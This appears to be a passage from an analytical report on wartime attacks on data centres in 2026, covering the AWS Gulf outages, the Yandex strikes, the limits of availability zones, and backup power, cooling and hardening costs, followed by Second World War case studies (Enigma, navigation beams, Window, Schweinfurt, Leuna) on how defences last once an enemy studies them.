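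Moving to the neighbouring country didn't always help. The software company Kong tried to run its services in Bahrain on 2 March but found that critical AWS services there were not responding, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI* reports that in July satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain.

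On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in one UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, many of them by restoring backups. Those who waited in Bahrain had fewer choices. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, states that its customers could neither move their systems there to another region nor restore a backup.

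The war in Ukraine produced a second series of strikes. From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud service. Drones hit its sites at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers* lists four Yandex data centres in Russia, so the company lost all or part of three in four days.

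It was at first unclear whether the drones at Sasovo were aimed at Yandex or at a machine-tool plant on the same grounds, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. President Zelenskyy later described the strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

Few of these sites served only AI.

| Site | Use | What happened in 2026 |
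|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | General cloud, including some AI services | Drone strikes in March; one zone's data unrecoverable |
| AWS, Bahrain | General cloud | Damage from March onwards; whole region offline since April |
| Ukrainian hosting companies | Websites and telecommunications | Russian strikes from 23 September |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Cloud, and two AI supercomputers | Complete shutdown |
| Yandex, Kaluga | Yandex's own services and cloud | Partial shutdown |
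| Yandex, Vladimir | Cloud, and one AI supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| Stargate UAE | AI only | Iranian threats; plan under review |

General cloud sites still matter to AI users. In mid-November, AWS's log still listed Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as disrupted in the UAE. The Vladimir strike stopped more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services, including developers' access to its language model YandexGPT, according to UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia*. Yandex later said that its three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. The company has an obvious reason to say so, and after the fire at Sasovo, Tom's Hardware had thought the machines were unlikely to have survived.

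Stargate UAE is the largest AI project that the attacks have called into question. It is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. DIGITIMES reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the campus in a video, according to Just Security. By September the UAE was revising its plans and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had signed a lease.

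### Why separate zones were not enough

Operators keep the zones of a region close together because distance slows some kinds of work. To avoid losing data, a program may write each change in two zones before it reports success. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart and at least 50 between sites 5,000 kilometres apart. A program that makes 20 such writes in a row would wait at least 20 milliseconds at the shorter distance and at least one second at the longer.

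AWS places the zones in a region up to about 100 kilometres apart (*Availability Zones*), and Microsoft gives a similar distance for its own (*What are availability zones?*). AWS designed this separation for fires, floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and failures of power or water. An AWS executive quoted by Data Center Dynamics argued that extra distance brings "diminishing returns" after a handful of miles. That is true of fires and tornadoes, but a drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres can reach every zone in a region.

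In a war, zones also no longer fail independently, because a country that has just hit one has shown it is willing and able to hit the next. A fourth zone in the same city would therefore hardly reduce the risk.

Yandex had the same problem when it lost its data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir, each of which housed a zone of its cloud. It called the rest of the cloud unstable and advised customers to use other recovery plans, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). By November it had restored all but 2.84 per cent of customers' data, which it could not recover. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data, Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports, and Yandex now turns backups on by default.

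A copy in a distant region would have protected most of what was lost in both wars. Operators usually let the copy lag a little because writing to it immediately would be slow. If it lags by five seconds and a service records 1,000 changes a second, a sudden loss destroys up to 5,000 changes. Most customers can accept that, though a bank may not. Some countries' laws also require certain data to stay within their borders, which limits where the copy can be kept.

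Model weights are unusually easy to back up because they rarely change and can be stored in advance at any site the operator trusts. Customers' conversations and uploaded documents need the same backups as any other data. Accelerators can't be copied this way, so after a strike an AI company may have everything it needs to restart the service except enough machines to run it.

### Four winters of attacks on Ukraine's power grid

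The data-centre strikes are too recent to show how protection holds up over years. Ukraine's power grid is the best-documented case of a country defending concentrated infrastructure against an enemy that keeps changing its methods. Russia began its mass strikes on the grid on 10 October 2022. During the first winter, missiles and drones mostly hit the large substations that carry power from plants to cities. On 23 November 2022, the damage disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear power stations from the grid, although no reactor had been destroyed.

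Ukraine responded with three levels of passive protection, meaning structures that shield equipment without shooting anything down.

| Level | Construction | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sandbags and wire cages filled with stone | Fragments from a nearby explosion |
| Second | Concrete walls and roofs around single transformers | A direct hit by an attack drone |
| Third | Much heavier reinforced structures | Heavier drones and some missiles |

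Ukrainian officials reported that the second level of protection saved transformers from direct drone hits. Builders can enclose a transformer, which is about the size of a small house, but not a power station with a turbine hall hundreds of metres long. From March 2024, Russia concentrated on the power stations. The better protection at substations may partly explain this shift, but Ukraine was also short of air-defence missiles that spring because the US Congress had delayed military aid. Zelenskyy said that of the eleven missiles Russia fired at the Trypilska power station in April 2024, the defenders shot down seven before running out of ammunition, and the other four destroyed the station.

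Ukraine's government estimated that Russian attacks in spring 2024 knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. In September 2024 the International Energy Agency estimated that supply had fallen more than 2 gigawatts short of the summer's peak demand of 12 gigawatts, and warned that the gap could reach 6 gigawatts in winter. In autumn 2025 Russia also attacked the production of gas, which fuels both heating and power stations. In January 2026 a strike left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating in freezing weather.

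Russia's drone attacks also grew, from dozens of drones at a time in 2022 to more than 800 in a single night in September 2025. Russia flew some of them higher, out of reach of the machine guns that had been a cheap way to stop them. If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, it will stop an entire wave of 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, and on average three will get through. Concrete that can withstand those three is therefore worth much more alongside air defence than on its own.

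Repairs did as much as protective walls to keep Ukraine's power on. By April 2023, six months after Russia's campaign against the grid began, Ukraine had restored enough of it to resume exporting electricity. Crews used stockpiled parts, but the largest transformers were hard to replace because they weigh over 200 tonnes and take a year or more to build. Much of Ukraine's high-voltage network also runs at 330 or 750 kilovolts, which few European countries use, so few could donate compatible spares. Russia sometimes struck the same site again and killed repair workers, so crews often had to wait for the danger to pass.

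Connections to other countries helped too. Ukraine joined the European grid in March 2022, and since December 2024 it has been able to import up to 2.1 gigawatts.

In June 2024 Zelenskyy also promised up to 1 gigawatt of small gas-fired plants that year and another 4 gigawatts in the years after. If 1 gigawatt comes from fifty plants of 20 megawatts, a missile that destroys one plant removes only 2 per cent of the capacity. The energy company DTEK also spread 200 megawatts of batteries over six sites in 2025. But the gas plants depend on one gas supply, so the 2025 attacks on gas production threatened all of them together.

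Accounts differ on how well the protection worked. In September 2024 the government removed Volodymyr Kudrytskyi as head of the grid company Ukrenergo, and officials blamed him for failing to protect its sites. Two foreign members of the company's supervisory board resigned and called the decision politically motivated. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Ukraine keeps most details of damage and protection secret. Figures for lost capacity also combine destroyed, damaged and occupied plants, and may count a plant twice if it is repaired and hit again. There is no reliable public total for restored capacity.

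The comparison with AI is loose because a country has to supply electricity where its people live, while an AI company can answer a user in Abu Dhabi from a data centre in Finland, with some delay. But an accelerator may be as hard to replace as a power transformer when every company wants the same chips.

### Backup power

A data centre can lose its power without any damage to the building. Normally, batteries take over at once and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators then run until their fuel runs out. At about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site burns 27,000 litres an hour, or roughly a tanker load. Two days' fuel is therefore about 1.3 million litres. After that, the site depends on open roads and on suppliers that hospitals are also asking for fuel.

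AWS lost both mains and generator power when the fire service shut them down. Designers who count on two independent supplies should therefore check who can switch off both. The Vladimir strike coincided with the shutdown of two substations, which also cut power to about 5,000 residents.

The backup batteries are themselves a fire risk. In September 2025 a lithium battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, and 647 government systems went offline. The fire also destroyed officials' work files that had no backup elsewhere. Keeping batteries in a separate fire compartment or building takes more space but prevents a battery fire from spreading to the servers.

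Backup systems at many sites can also react at once. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage, and about 60 data centres disconnected from the grid within seconds, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too high. The data centres stayed in service, but as AI sites grow, settings that protect individual buildings could help destabilise the grid they share.

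### Cooling and building controls

Nearly all the electricity that enters an accelerator leaves it as heat. Suppose one megawatt of equipment stands in a room with 1,000 cubic metres of air. Warming that air by one degree takes about 1.2 megajoules, so without cooling it would warm by about 0.8 degrees a second. Machines and walls absorb some of the heat, but staff still have minutes at most before the equipment has to stop. Many AI racks use liquid cooling because air can't carry their heat away fast enough, and these racks have even less time if the pumps fail.

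A tank of chilled water can keep a site cool for a short time if its chillers stop. Absorbing one megawatt of heat for ten minutes takes about 14 cubic metres of water if the water warms by ten degrees, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 1,400 cubic metres, more than half an Olympic swimming pool. Ten minutes is enough to restart pumps and chillers after a power cut, but not to repair a damaged chiller plant. Cooling equipment often has to be on a roof because it releases heat into the open air, so concrete walls around the computers alone would leave it exposed to attack.

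A chilled-water tank helps only if its valves are open. In October 2023, a contractor working on a Singapore data centre sent a wrong signal that closed the valves of its tanks. The building overheated, and customers of the banks DBS and Citibank could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. Both banks had backup sites, but faults in their networks delayed the switch.

An intruder could deliberately cause the same kind of failure that a contractor caused by mistake, because building controls are computers connected to pumps, valves and switches. In December 2015, hackers took over operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers also switched off backup power in some of the companies' own control centres. Crews restored the supply within hours by driving to the substations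 and closing the breakers by hand, which worked because the equipment could still run without its computers.

This suggests that an AI operator should keep its building controls on a separate network from the one that serves customers, and give suppliers remote access only during a job. Simple electrical or mechanical limits should keep pumps and valves out of dangerous states, whatever commands the software sends. Staff also have to be able to run the cooling by hand, and to have tried it. NIST's draft on AI data centres leaves these systems to later work, so operators have to look elsewhere for guidance.

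### Which protection is worth paying for?

Governments can begin by declaring data centres critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom did so in September 2024, which gives operators closer contact with security agencies and more government help in an emergency. The designation can also justify giving data centres priority for power and fuel. But it doesn't provide funding for walls or generators, and giving data centres priority in a fuel shortage leaves less for other users.

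After the October strikes, a Russian decree ordered private data centres to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the state asks, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). This is quick because it needs no construction. But industry sources estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud capacity was already in use, so the requirement burdens operators and their other customers.

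Hardening takes longer. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports that in late October Russia's digital ministry recommended reinforced or underground sites, which cost 30 to 40 per cent more than ordinary ones. Experts expect Russia to build five to ten underground sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031, for a total of 25 to 100 megawatts. The damaged Kaluga site alone had 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, so building underground can protect the most important systems but not most of the industry.

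Whether hardening pays depends mostly on where the site is. Suppose an AI data centre is worth $10 billion, with a third of that in the building, power and cooling and the rest in computers. If hardening adds 35 per cent to the cost of the building, power and cooling, the owner spends about $1.2 billion more. If the yearly chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the owner would need more than a century to recover the extra cost. At 1 in 20, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and the owner would recover it in less than three years. These figures assume that the protection always works, and they count only the owner's property. Customers lose money too, but the owner doesn't bear that loss unless a contract or the law requires it. That is a fair argument for public funding or a legal minimum standard of protection, particularly where hospitals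 and banks depend on the site.

Who should pay is a harder question for air defence. A long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a Patriot interceptor costs about four million. Cheaper interceptors are appearing. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that wants to protect data centres and grid sites with autonomous interceptor drones, but a product announcement doesn't show that they work under attack. In many countries, including the United States, the law treats drones as aircraft, which private companies generally may not shoot down. The state therefore has to provide the defence or license it, and any air-defence battery that guards a data centre is unavailable to guard a city or a power station.

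Choosing a safer site avoids much of this expense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and can't move, and that cloud companies probably can't promise Gulf customers that the disruptions won't recur. Soliman (2026) argues in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* that AI work doesn't have to leave the region. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that analysts expected businesses to spread their data over more places, to Europe's benefit, rather than abandon the Gulf.

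Spreading an AI service across several sites seems the better way to protect it. A company can serve local customers from the Gulf for as long as the site survives, if it has capacity elsewhere and keeps nothing essential at the Gulf site. This works less well for a 5-gigawatt campus, because no other site could take over that much work. Stargate UAE would be safer as several smaller sites far apart, although each would need its own power connection, cooling and guards.

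Data centres far from a war are also at risk. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, warns that domestic attackers could use commercial drones against American data centres, according to Thanh Niên. In October 2026, attackers tried to set fire to a site in Vilnius. Lithuanian officials blamed Russia, though CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely after equipment for the Starlink satellite network. Fences, guards and fire compartments are more useful against such attackers than bunkers, and cost far less.

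Yandex tried a cheaper protection in November, when it opened a new zone without saying where it is. A small site in an ordinary building may stay hidden for some time. But a large AI data centre's power lines and cooling plant are visible in satellite images, so secrecy will protect little more than the layout inside.

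## What happened in wartime when the enemy learned the defence?

Governments and companies keep most details of the 2026 strikes secret, so outsiders can see what the attackers hit but seldom what they knew beforehand. Both sides' archives from the Second World War are largely open, so historians can compare what the users of a secret method believed about it with what the enemy had already worked out. The four cases below concern a cipher, a series of radio beams, a trick against radar, and factories. The beams and the radar trick served bombers, so in those two cases the side that needed protection was the attacker, but there too one side changed its method and the other tried to catch up.

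### The German navy's fourth rotor

German submarines, or U-boats, hunted Allied convoys in packs directed by radio from headquarters. The German navy enciphered these messages on Enigma, an electrical machine that scrambled each letter through rotors, wired wheels that turned as the operator typed. The machine held three rotors from a set of eight, so there were 8 × 7 × 6, or 336, ways to choose and arrange them. It also had many other settings, and most of the settings changed every day.

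British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used machines called bombes to search for Enigma settings. A bombe needed a crib, a piece of text that the codebreakers expected a message to contain. Many cribs came from weather reports. A U-boat shortened its report with a codebook and enciphered it on Enigma, and the German weather service then rebroadcast the information in a weaker cipher that Bletchley could read. With a copy of the codebook, the codebreakers could use the rebroadcast to reconstruct what the U-boat's operator had typed.

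Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* also reports that the navy changed the order of the rotors only every two days. So once the codebreakers had solved the first day's settings, a bombe with a good crib could find the second day's in under 20 minutes.

The German navy replaced its weather codebook on 20 January 1942 (Erskine, 2008, *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*). On 1 February it gave the Atlantic U-boats their own cipher, which Bletchley called Shark, and a machine with a fourth rotor.

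Bletchley already knew the wiring of the new rotor, because German operators had made mistakes with it before it officially came into use. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* gives the example of a wrongly enciphered signal from December 1941. But knowing the wiring was little use without cribs, which Bletchley lost when the Germans introduced a new codebook. Bletchley could not read Shark until 13 December 1942, 315 days after the rotor officially came into use.

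One measure of how much this helped is the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats intercepted, which the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer calculated in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, three talks from 1977 by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles.

| Period | Could the Allies read the U-boats' messages? | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Yes, at once | 4% |
| Rest of 1941 | Yes, after a short delay | 18% |
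| July to December 1942 | No | 34% |
| January 1943 | Yes, often at once | 20% |

The comparison is reasonable because the average number of U-boats on the route was only slightly higher in late 1942 than in late 1941. In January 1943 it was much higher, at 40 instead of 24, yet the U-boats still found a smaller share of the convoys. Rohwer thought the Allies' inability to read Shark mattered little before July 1942, because until then the U-boats were mostly hunting alone off the American coast and needed few orders. The German navy therefore benefited fully from its new cipher for about half the time it stayed unbroken.

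Shark's main weakness was its compatibility with the older machine. Many ships and shore stations still had only three-rotor machines, so the designers gave the fourth rotor one neutral position, at which the new machine behaved exactly like the old one. Sale explains that the U-boats sent their weather reports in this position so that stations with the older machine could read them.

On 30 October 1942, British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and brought out the new weather codebook. Two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, went down with the submarine. The codebook didn't reach the codebreakers until 24 November, for reasons nobody has explained. They broke into Shark 19 days later. They had found that the weather reports used only the neutral position of the fourth rotor, so a bombe could test 60 rotor orders in about 17 hours. If the U-boats had used all 26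 positions, the test would have taken 26 times as long, or 442 hours.

That difference decided whether the messages were useful. Patrick Beesly, who had worked in the British navy's submarine tracking room, said that intelligence more than 48 hours old was likely to be out of date. An answer after 18 days would have come too late to reroute a convoy.

The German navy issued another weather codebook on 10 March 1943, and Bletchley warned that it might lose Shark for months. The codebreakers were reading Shark again within nine days. The sailors who boarded U-559 had also saved the codebook for reporting convoys, and the U-boats sent those reports in the neutral position too. By Erskine's count, the codebreakers eventually found the settings for 90 of the 112 days up to the end of June, though sometimes a week or more late.

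Between 1 February 1942 and 19 March 1943, Shark was secure for 324 days out of 411, so the share of time the defence protected, *a*/(*a* + *d*), was 79 per cent. But the 87 insecure days included December and January, when Erskine estimates that reading Shark probably helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of shipping. The navy kept changing its keys and codebooks but never removed the neutral position, so each change left the codebreakers with the easier version of the problem. An AI company makes the same mistake if it rotates its keys every day but leaves an old interface open for customers who have not upgraded.

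Full use of the fourth rotor would have helped the Germans for a limited time. British four-rotor bombes entered service in June 1943, and American ones in August. Some keys from that summer still took up to 26 days to find, but from September the codebreakers usually needed less than a day. The German navy made a more effective change late in the war, when it began giving individual ships their own ciphers. Beesly said the Allies could not break these quickly enough, and that he was amazed the Germans had not made more radical changes earlier.

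Like the Germans, the Allies wrongly trusted their own ciphers while breaking the enemy's. Until June 1943, German codebreakers read many of the messages that gave convoys their routes. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a study for the US Navy, examined 266 convoys. U-boats found 49 per cent of the convoys about which the Germans had useful decrypts and 26 per cent of the others. American codebreakers became convinced of the leak in March 1943, when U-boat headquarters reacted within hours to a secret order diverting a convoy. They could see this reaction only because they were reading German messages.

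Accounts differ on when the fourth rotor was introduced and how much the codebreaking achieved. Rohwer dated the rotor to March 1943, a year later than Erskine does, and thought it caused the nine-day gap that month. Erskine's date fits the ten-month blackout better, and the codebook explains the gap. Erskine believes that without the codebreaking, the invasion of Europe would probably have been delayed until 1945. Beesly was more cautious about such guesses but also expected a later and costlier victory, and none of the three thinks Germany would have won.

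### Three beams over Britain

In 1940, bomber crews flying at night often could not find a city, let alone a factory. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, solved this with radio. In its first system, Knickebein, a transmitter on the Continent sent out two beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes. The signals merged into a steady tone where the beams overlapped, and the pilot followed the path where he heard that tone. A second transmitter sent a beam across this path, and the crew dropped its bombs where the two met.

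German bombers picked up Knickebein's radio beams with the receiver they already carried for landing in bad weather. This made the system easy to introduce, but it also meant that every bomber wrecked in Britain contained part of it. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, learned from engineers that the receiver was much more sensitive than a landing aid needed to be. He also had a scrap of paper from a crashed aircraft, remarks by prisoners and an Enigma decrypt that named the system. On the night of 21 June 1940, a British aircraft sent to look for the beams found them.

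The British first jammed the Knickebein beams with hospital equipment, and later with purpose-built transmitters that sent out extra dashes. These transmitters were working by September, when the Luftwaffe began its main night campaign, so Knickebein had lost much of its value before the Germans needed it most.

The second system, X-Gerät, used higher frequencies and special receivers, which only one unit carried. That unit's aircraft went ahead and lit fires for the rest to aim at. They flew along one beam and crossed three others, the last two about 20 and 5 kilometres before the target. A clock on board measured how long the aircraft took to cover the 15 kilometres between those two beams and released the bombs after another third of that time, so the crew did not need to know the aircraft's exact ground speed.

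On 14 November 1940 this unit led the raid that destroyed the centre of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. British jammers were transmitting that night, but they sent a tone of 1,500 cycles a second, and the filter in the German receivers accepted 2,000. An aircraft carrying X-Gerät had come down on a beach in Dorset eight days before the raid, but the army and navy argued over who should salvage it, and the sea damaged the equipment. When specialists examined the filter, they found the mistake, and the jamming then worked much better.

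Most historians now reject the claim, made in a 1974 book, that Churchill knew Coventry was the target and let the city burn to protect the secret of Enigma. The records show that he expected a raid on London. It is less clear whether jamming the beams with the right tone would have saved the city, because the moon was bright and, once the first fires had caught, more than 400 bombers could aim at them without a beam.

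The third system, Y-Gerät, needed only one ground station. The station sent a signal to the aircraft, the aircraft sent it back, and the delay gave the distance. The British picked up the aircraft's reply and retransmitted it from the BBC's unused television transmitter in London, which made the measured distance wrong. They began in February 1941, within weeks of the system's first heavy use, and kept the power low at first so that the Germans would blame their own equipment.

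The British caught up faster each time, partly because they had learned what to look for. The Germans changed frequencies, receivers and methods, but every system sent radio signals across Britain, where the British could measure them. The beams often came on hours before a raid, which could also reveal the target. In May 1941 the Luftwaffe moved most of its bombers east for the attack on the Soviet Union, so nobody knows how long a fourth system would have lasted. Jones's memoir, the best-known account of these events, is detailed and persuasive but centres on his own part in them.

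### Window over Hamburg

By 1943 the British were sending large bomber fleets over Germany at night. Germany had divided the approaches into boxes. In each box, one radar followed a bomber and another followed a German fighter. A controller on the ground guided the fighter by radio until its own radar picked up the bomber.

Window was the British code name for bundles of metal-coated paper strips. A strip reflects radar most strongly when its length is about half the radar's wavelength. The German control radars used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the strips were about 27 centimetres long. Thousands of them drifting down filled the radar screens with false echoes.

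The Royal Air Force first used Window on 24 July 1943, at the start of four heavy raids on Hamburg that killed about 37,000 people. It had lost about 6 per cent of its bombers in earlier raids on the city.

| Night raid | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
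| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| Berlin, 23 August | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |
| Leipzig, 19 February 1944 | 823 | 78 | 9.5% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 795 | 95 | 11.9% |

At the old loss rate, the British would have lost about 186 bombers in the four Hamburg raids instead of 87. But losses rose on every raid, and by the fourth they were more than halfway back to the old level, though a thunderstorm caused some of them. The later rows exaggerate the change, because Berlin, Leipzig and Nuremberg lie much deeper in Germany than Hamburg, which gave the fighters more time. It is fairer to compare the later Berlin raids with three raids there in March 1943, before Window, when the British lost between 2 and 6 per cent.

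The Germans recovered quickly because they were already testing a method that did not depend on radar. Hajo Herrmann, a bomber pilot, had proposed that single-seat day fighters should wait above the target city and attack whatever they could see against the fires and searchlights. His first unit formed in June 1943, a month before Hamburg. The Luftwaffe expanded the method, called Wilde Sau (wild boar), immediately after Hamburg. But it needed good weather and the pilots had many accidents, so its use declined during the winter.

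Zahme Sau (tame boar) lasted longer. Controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bomber stream was heading, sending the fighters to join it and find their own targets. Window hid individual aircraft, but the cloud of false echoes still showed roughly where the stream was.

Over the winter the Germans introduced the SN-2 radar for night fighters, which used waves of about 3.3 metres. The existing strips hardly disturbed it, because a strip would have needed to be about 1.65 metres long to have the same effect. The British did not know the radar's details until July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake with an SN-2 on board. Within weeks the British were using countermeasures, including longer strips.

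Window cut bomber losses sharply for about a month. It also permanently reduced the importance of the system of boxes. Some historians think this eventually helped the Luftwaffe by forcing it to move away from a rigid system that a concentrated stream of bombers could already overwhelm.

They also disagree about the timing. The British could have used Window in 1942, but held it back for more than a year because they feared the Germans would copy it and blind British radar. The Germans had invented the same thing and were hiding it for the same reason. Critics of the delay point to the roughly 870 bombers the British lost in the campaign against the Ruhr between March and July 1943. Its defenders reply that the Luftwaffe still had a strong bomber force in the west in 1942, and that Britain did not yet have radar that could cope with the strips. The delay probably lasted too long, since it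 protected a secret the enemy already had, though the British could not have known that for certain.

### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

Concentrated factories are more like data centres than ciphers are, because their owners can't replace them in a day. Ball bearings let the moving parts of aircraft, tanks and guns turn smoothly. About half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, which American planners saw as a single point of failure.

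The best-known assessment is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on captured German records and interviews with German officials. On 17 August 1943, about 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in daylight, and 36 did not return. In September, output from the plants there was 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but German fighters attacked the bombers heavily beyond the range of their escorts. The Survey puts the losses at 62 of the 228 bombers that reached the target, while most histories give 60. After losing about a quarter of that force, the Americans did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

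Germany used the time to put one official in charge of the industry, with priority over almost everyone else for workers and materials. He spread production over more places, and engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings. The plants' machines were damaged much less than the buildings, so many could be moved and restarted.

Stocks covered the gap in the meantime. If Schweinfurt made half of the country's bearings and its output fell to 35 per cent of its former level, national output fell by 0.5 × 0.65, or about a third. Two months' stock (an illustrative figure) would have covered that shortfall for about six months. Production had recovered to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

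Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, took a different view of how close the Americans had come. He said after the war that continuous attacks on the whole bearing industry would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. His claim and the Survey's can both be true, since the Survey judged the actual raids and he was describing a hypothetical campaign. His estimate is hard to test, and he had no stocktaking to support the four-month limit.

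Leuna, in central Germany, was the largest of the plants that made fuel from coal. The Americans first attacked it on 12 May 1944. By then, long-range fighters could escort bombers all the way, and the Luftwaffe had lost many of its experienced pilots. The bombers could therefore return as often as the weather allowed. The Survey gives the following history of the plant.

| Attacks in 1944 | Time before production restarted | Highest output afterwards, as a share of capacity |
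|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75% |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53% |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35% |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 11 weeks | 28% |
| Six heavy attacks, November and December | Not stated | 15% |

Repair crews often restarted Leuna within days, but the plant reached a lower level of output each time, partly because the attacks came closer together and partly because patched pipes and pressure vessels could not do the work of sound ones. In July, someone measuring only how quickly the plant restarted would have thought its defence was improving.

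Leuna also had a very effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. These made the bombing inaccurate and expensive but did not stop it. The Allies attacked 22 times, about once every two weeks, flying 6,552 bomber sorties and dropping more than 18,000 tons of bombs. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

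Germany tried to protect its fuel in the way that had worked for bearings. It assigned some 350,000 workers, many of them forced labourers, to repair the plants and build smaller ones, partly underground. Fuel plants were harder to disperse because each is a single connected system of compressors, pipes and high-pressure vessels, whereas a bearing factory consists largely of separate machine tools that a lorry can carry to another building. Most of the underground plants were unfinished when the war ended. Germany could not rely on stocks either, because the armed forces were using fuel faster than the industry could make it. The synthetic plants' combined output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September 1944.

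The attackers also had better information about fuel than about bearings. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed the fuel plants to see when they were working again, and decrypted German messages reported shortages. At Schweinfurt, the Allies could see ruined roofs but not the stocks, the redesigned equipment or the machines that still worked under the rubble. Hiding its recovery may have protected the bearing industry almost as much as the recovery itself, although the bombers' losses in October 1943 would have kept them away for a time anyway.

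### How far the comparison goes

The table puts the cases side by side and treats the two industries separately, since their defences ended so differently.

| Case | What it protected | What changed | How long the advantage lasted | How the other side learned | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Enigma | Orders to the Atlantic U-boats | Fourth rotor, separate cipher, new codebook | Ten months | German mistakes and captured codebooks | A setting kept for older machines |
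| Navigation beams | The aim of German bombers at night | Three systems in turn | About three months for X-Gerät, weeks for Y-Gerät | Decrypts, prisoners, wrecks and listening flights | Jamming, then the move east |
| Window | British bombers at night | Metal strips that confused radar | About a month for the largest effect | The strips were visible from the first night | Tactics that needed less radar, then a new radar |
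| Schweinfurt | The supply of ball bearings | Stocks, redesign and dispersal | Until the end of the war | The Allies saw the damage but misjudged the recovery | Nothing did |
| Leuna | The supply of fuel | Repair, smoke and guns | About two months of partial recoveries | Photographs and decrypts | Attacks more frequent than repairs |

Four cases are too few to show how often a defence fails once the enemy studies it, and these are famous because something dramatic happened. The same archives contain less dramatic successes. The German navy had separate ciphers for special operations by its large ships and for its raiders on distant oceans, and to Beesly's knowledge nobody ever broke them. Bletchley also seldom, if ever, read the navy's staff messages, which operators enciphered twice. These defences may have held partly because Bletchley concentrated on the ciphers that mattered most.

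Analysts working from wartime records can also credit a success to the wrong cause. During the war, American analysts measured how well ships and aircraft searched for U-boats, but for secrecy nobody told them which targets the codebreakers had already located. The Operations Evaluation Group later revisited the analysis because it feared that some of the resulting figures, still used for planning, were wrong. Popular histories written before the 1970s also omit the codebreaking.

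All four contests were between states at war. A criminal group could not sustain a campaign like the 22 bombing raids on Leuna, and most people who attack an AI service would give up much sooner. The comparison fits best when the attacker is also a state, as in the drone strikes of 2026.

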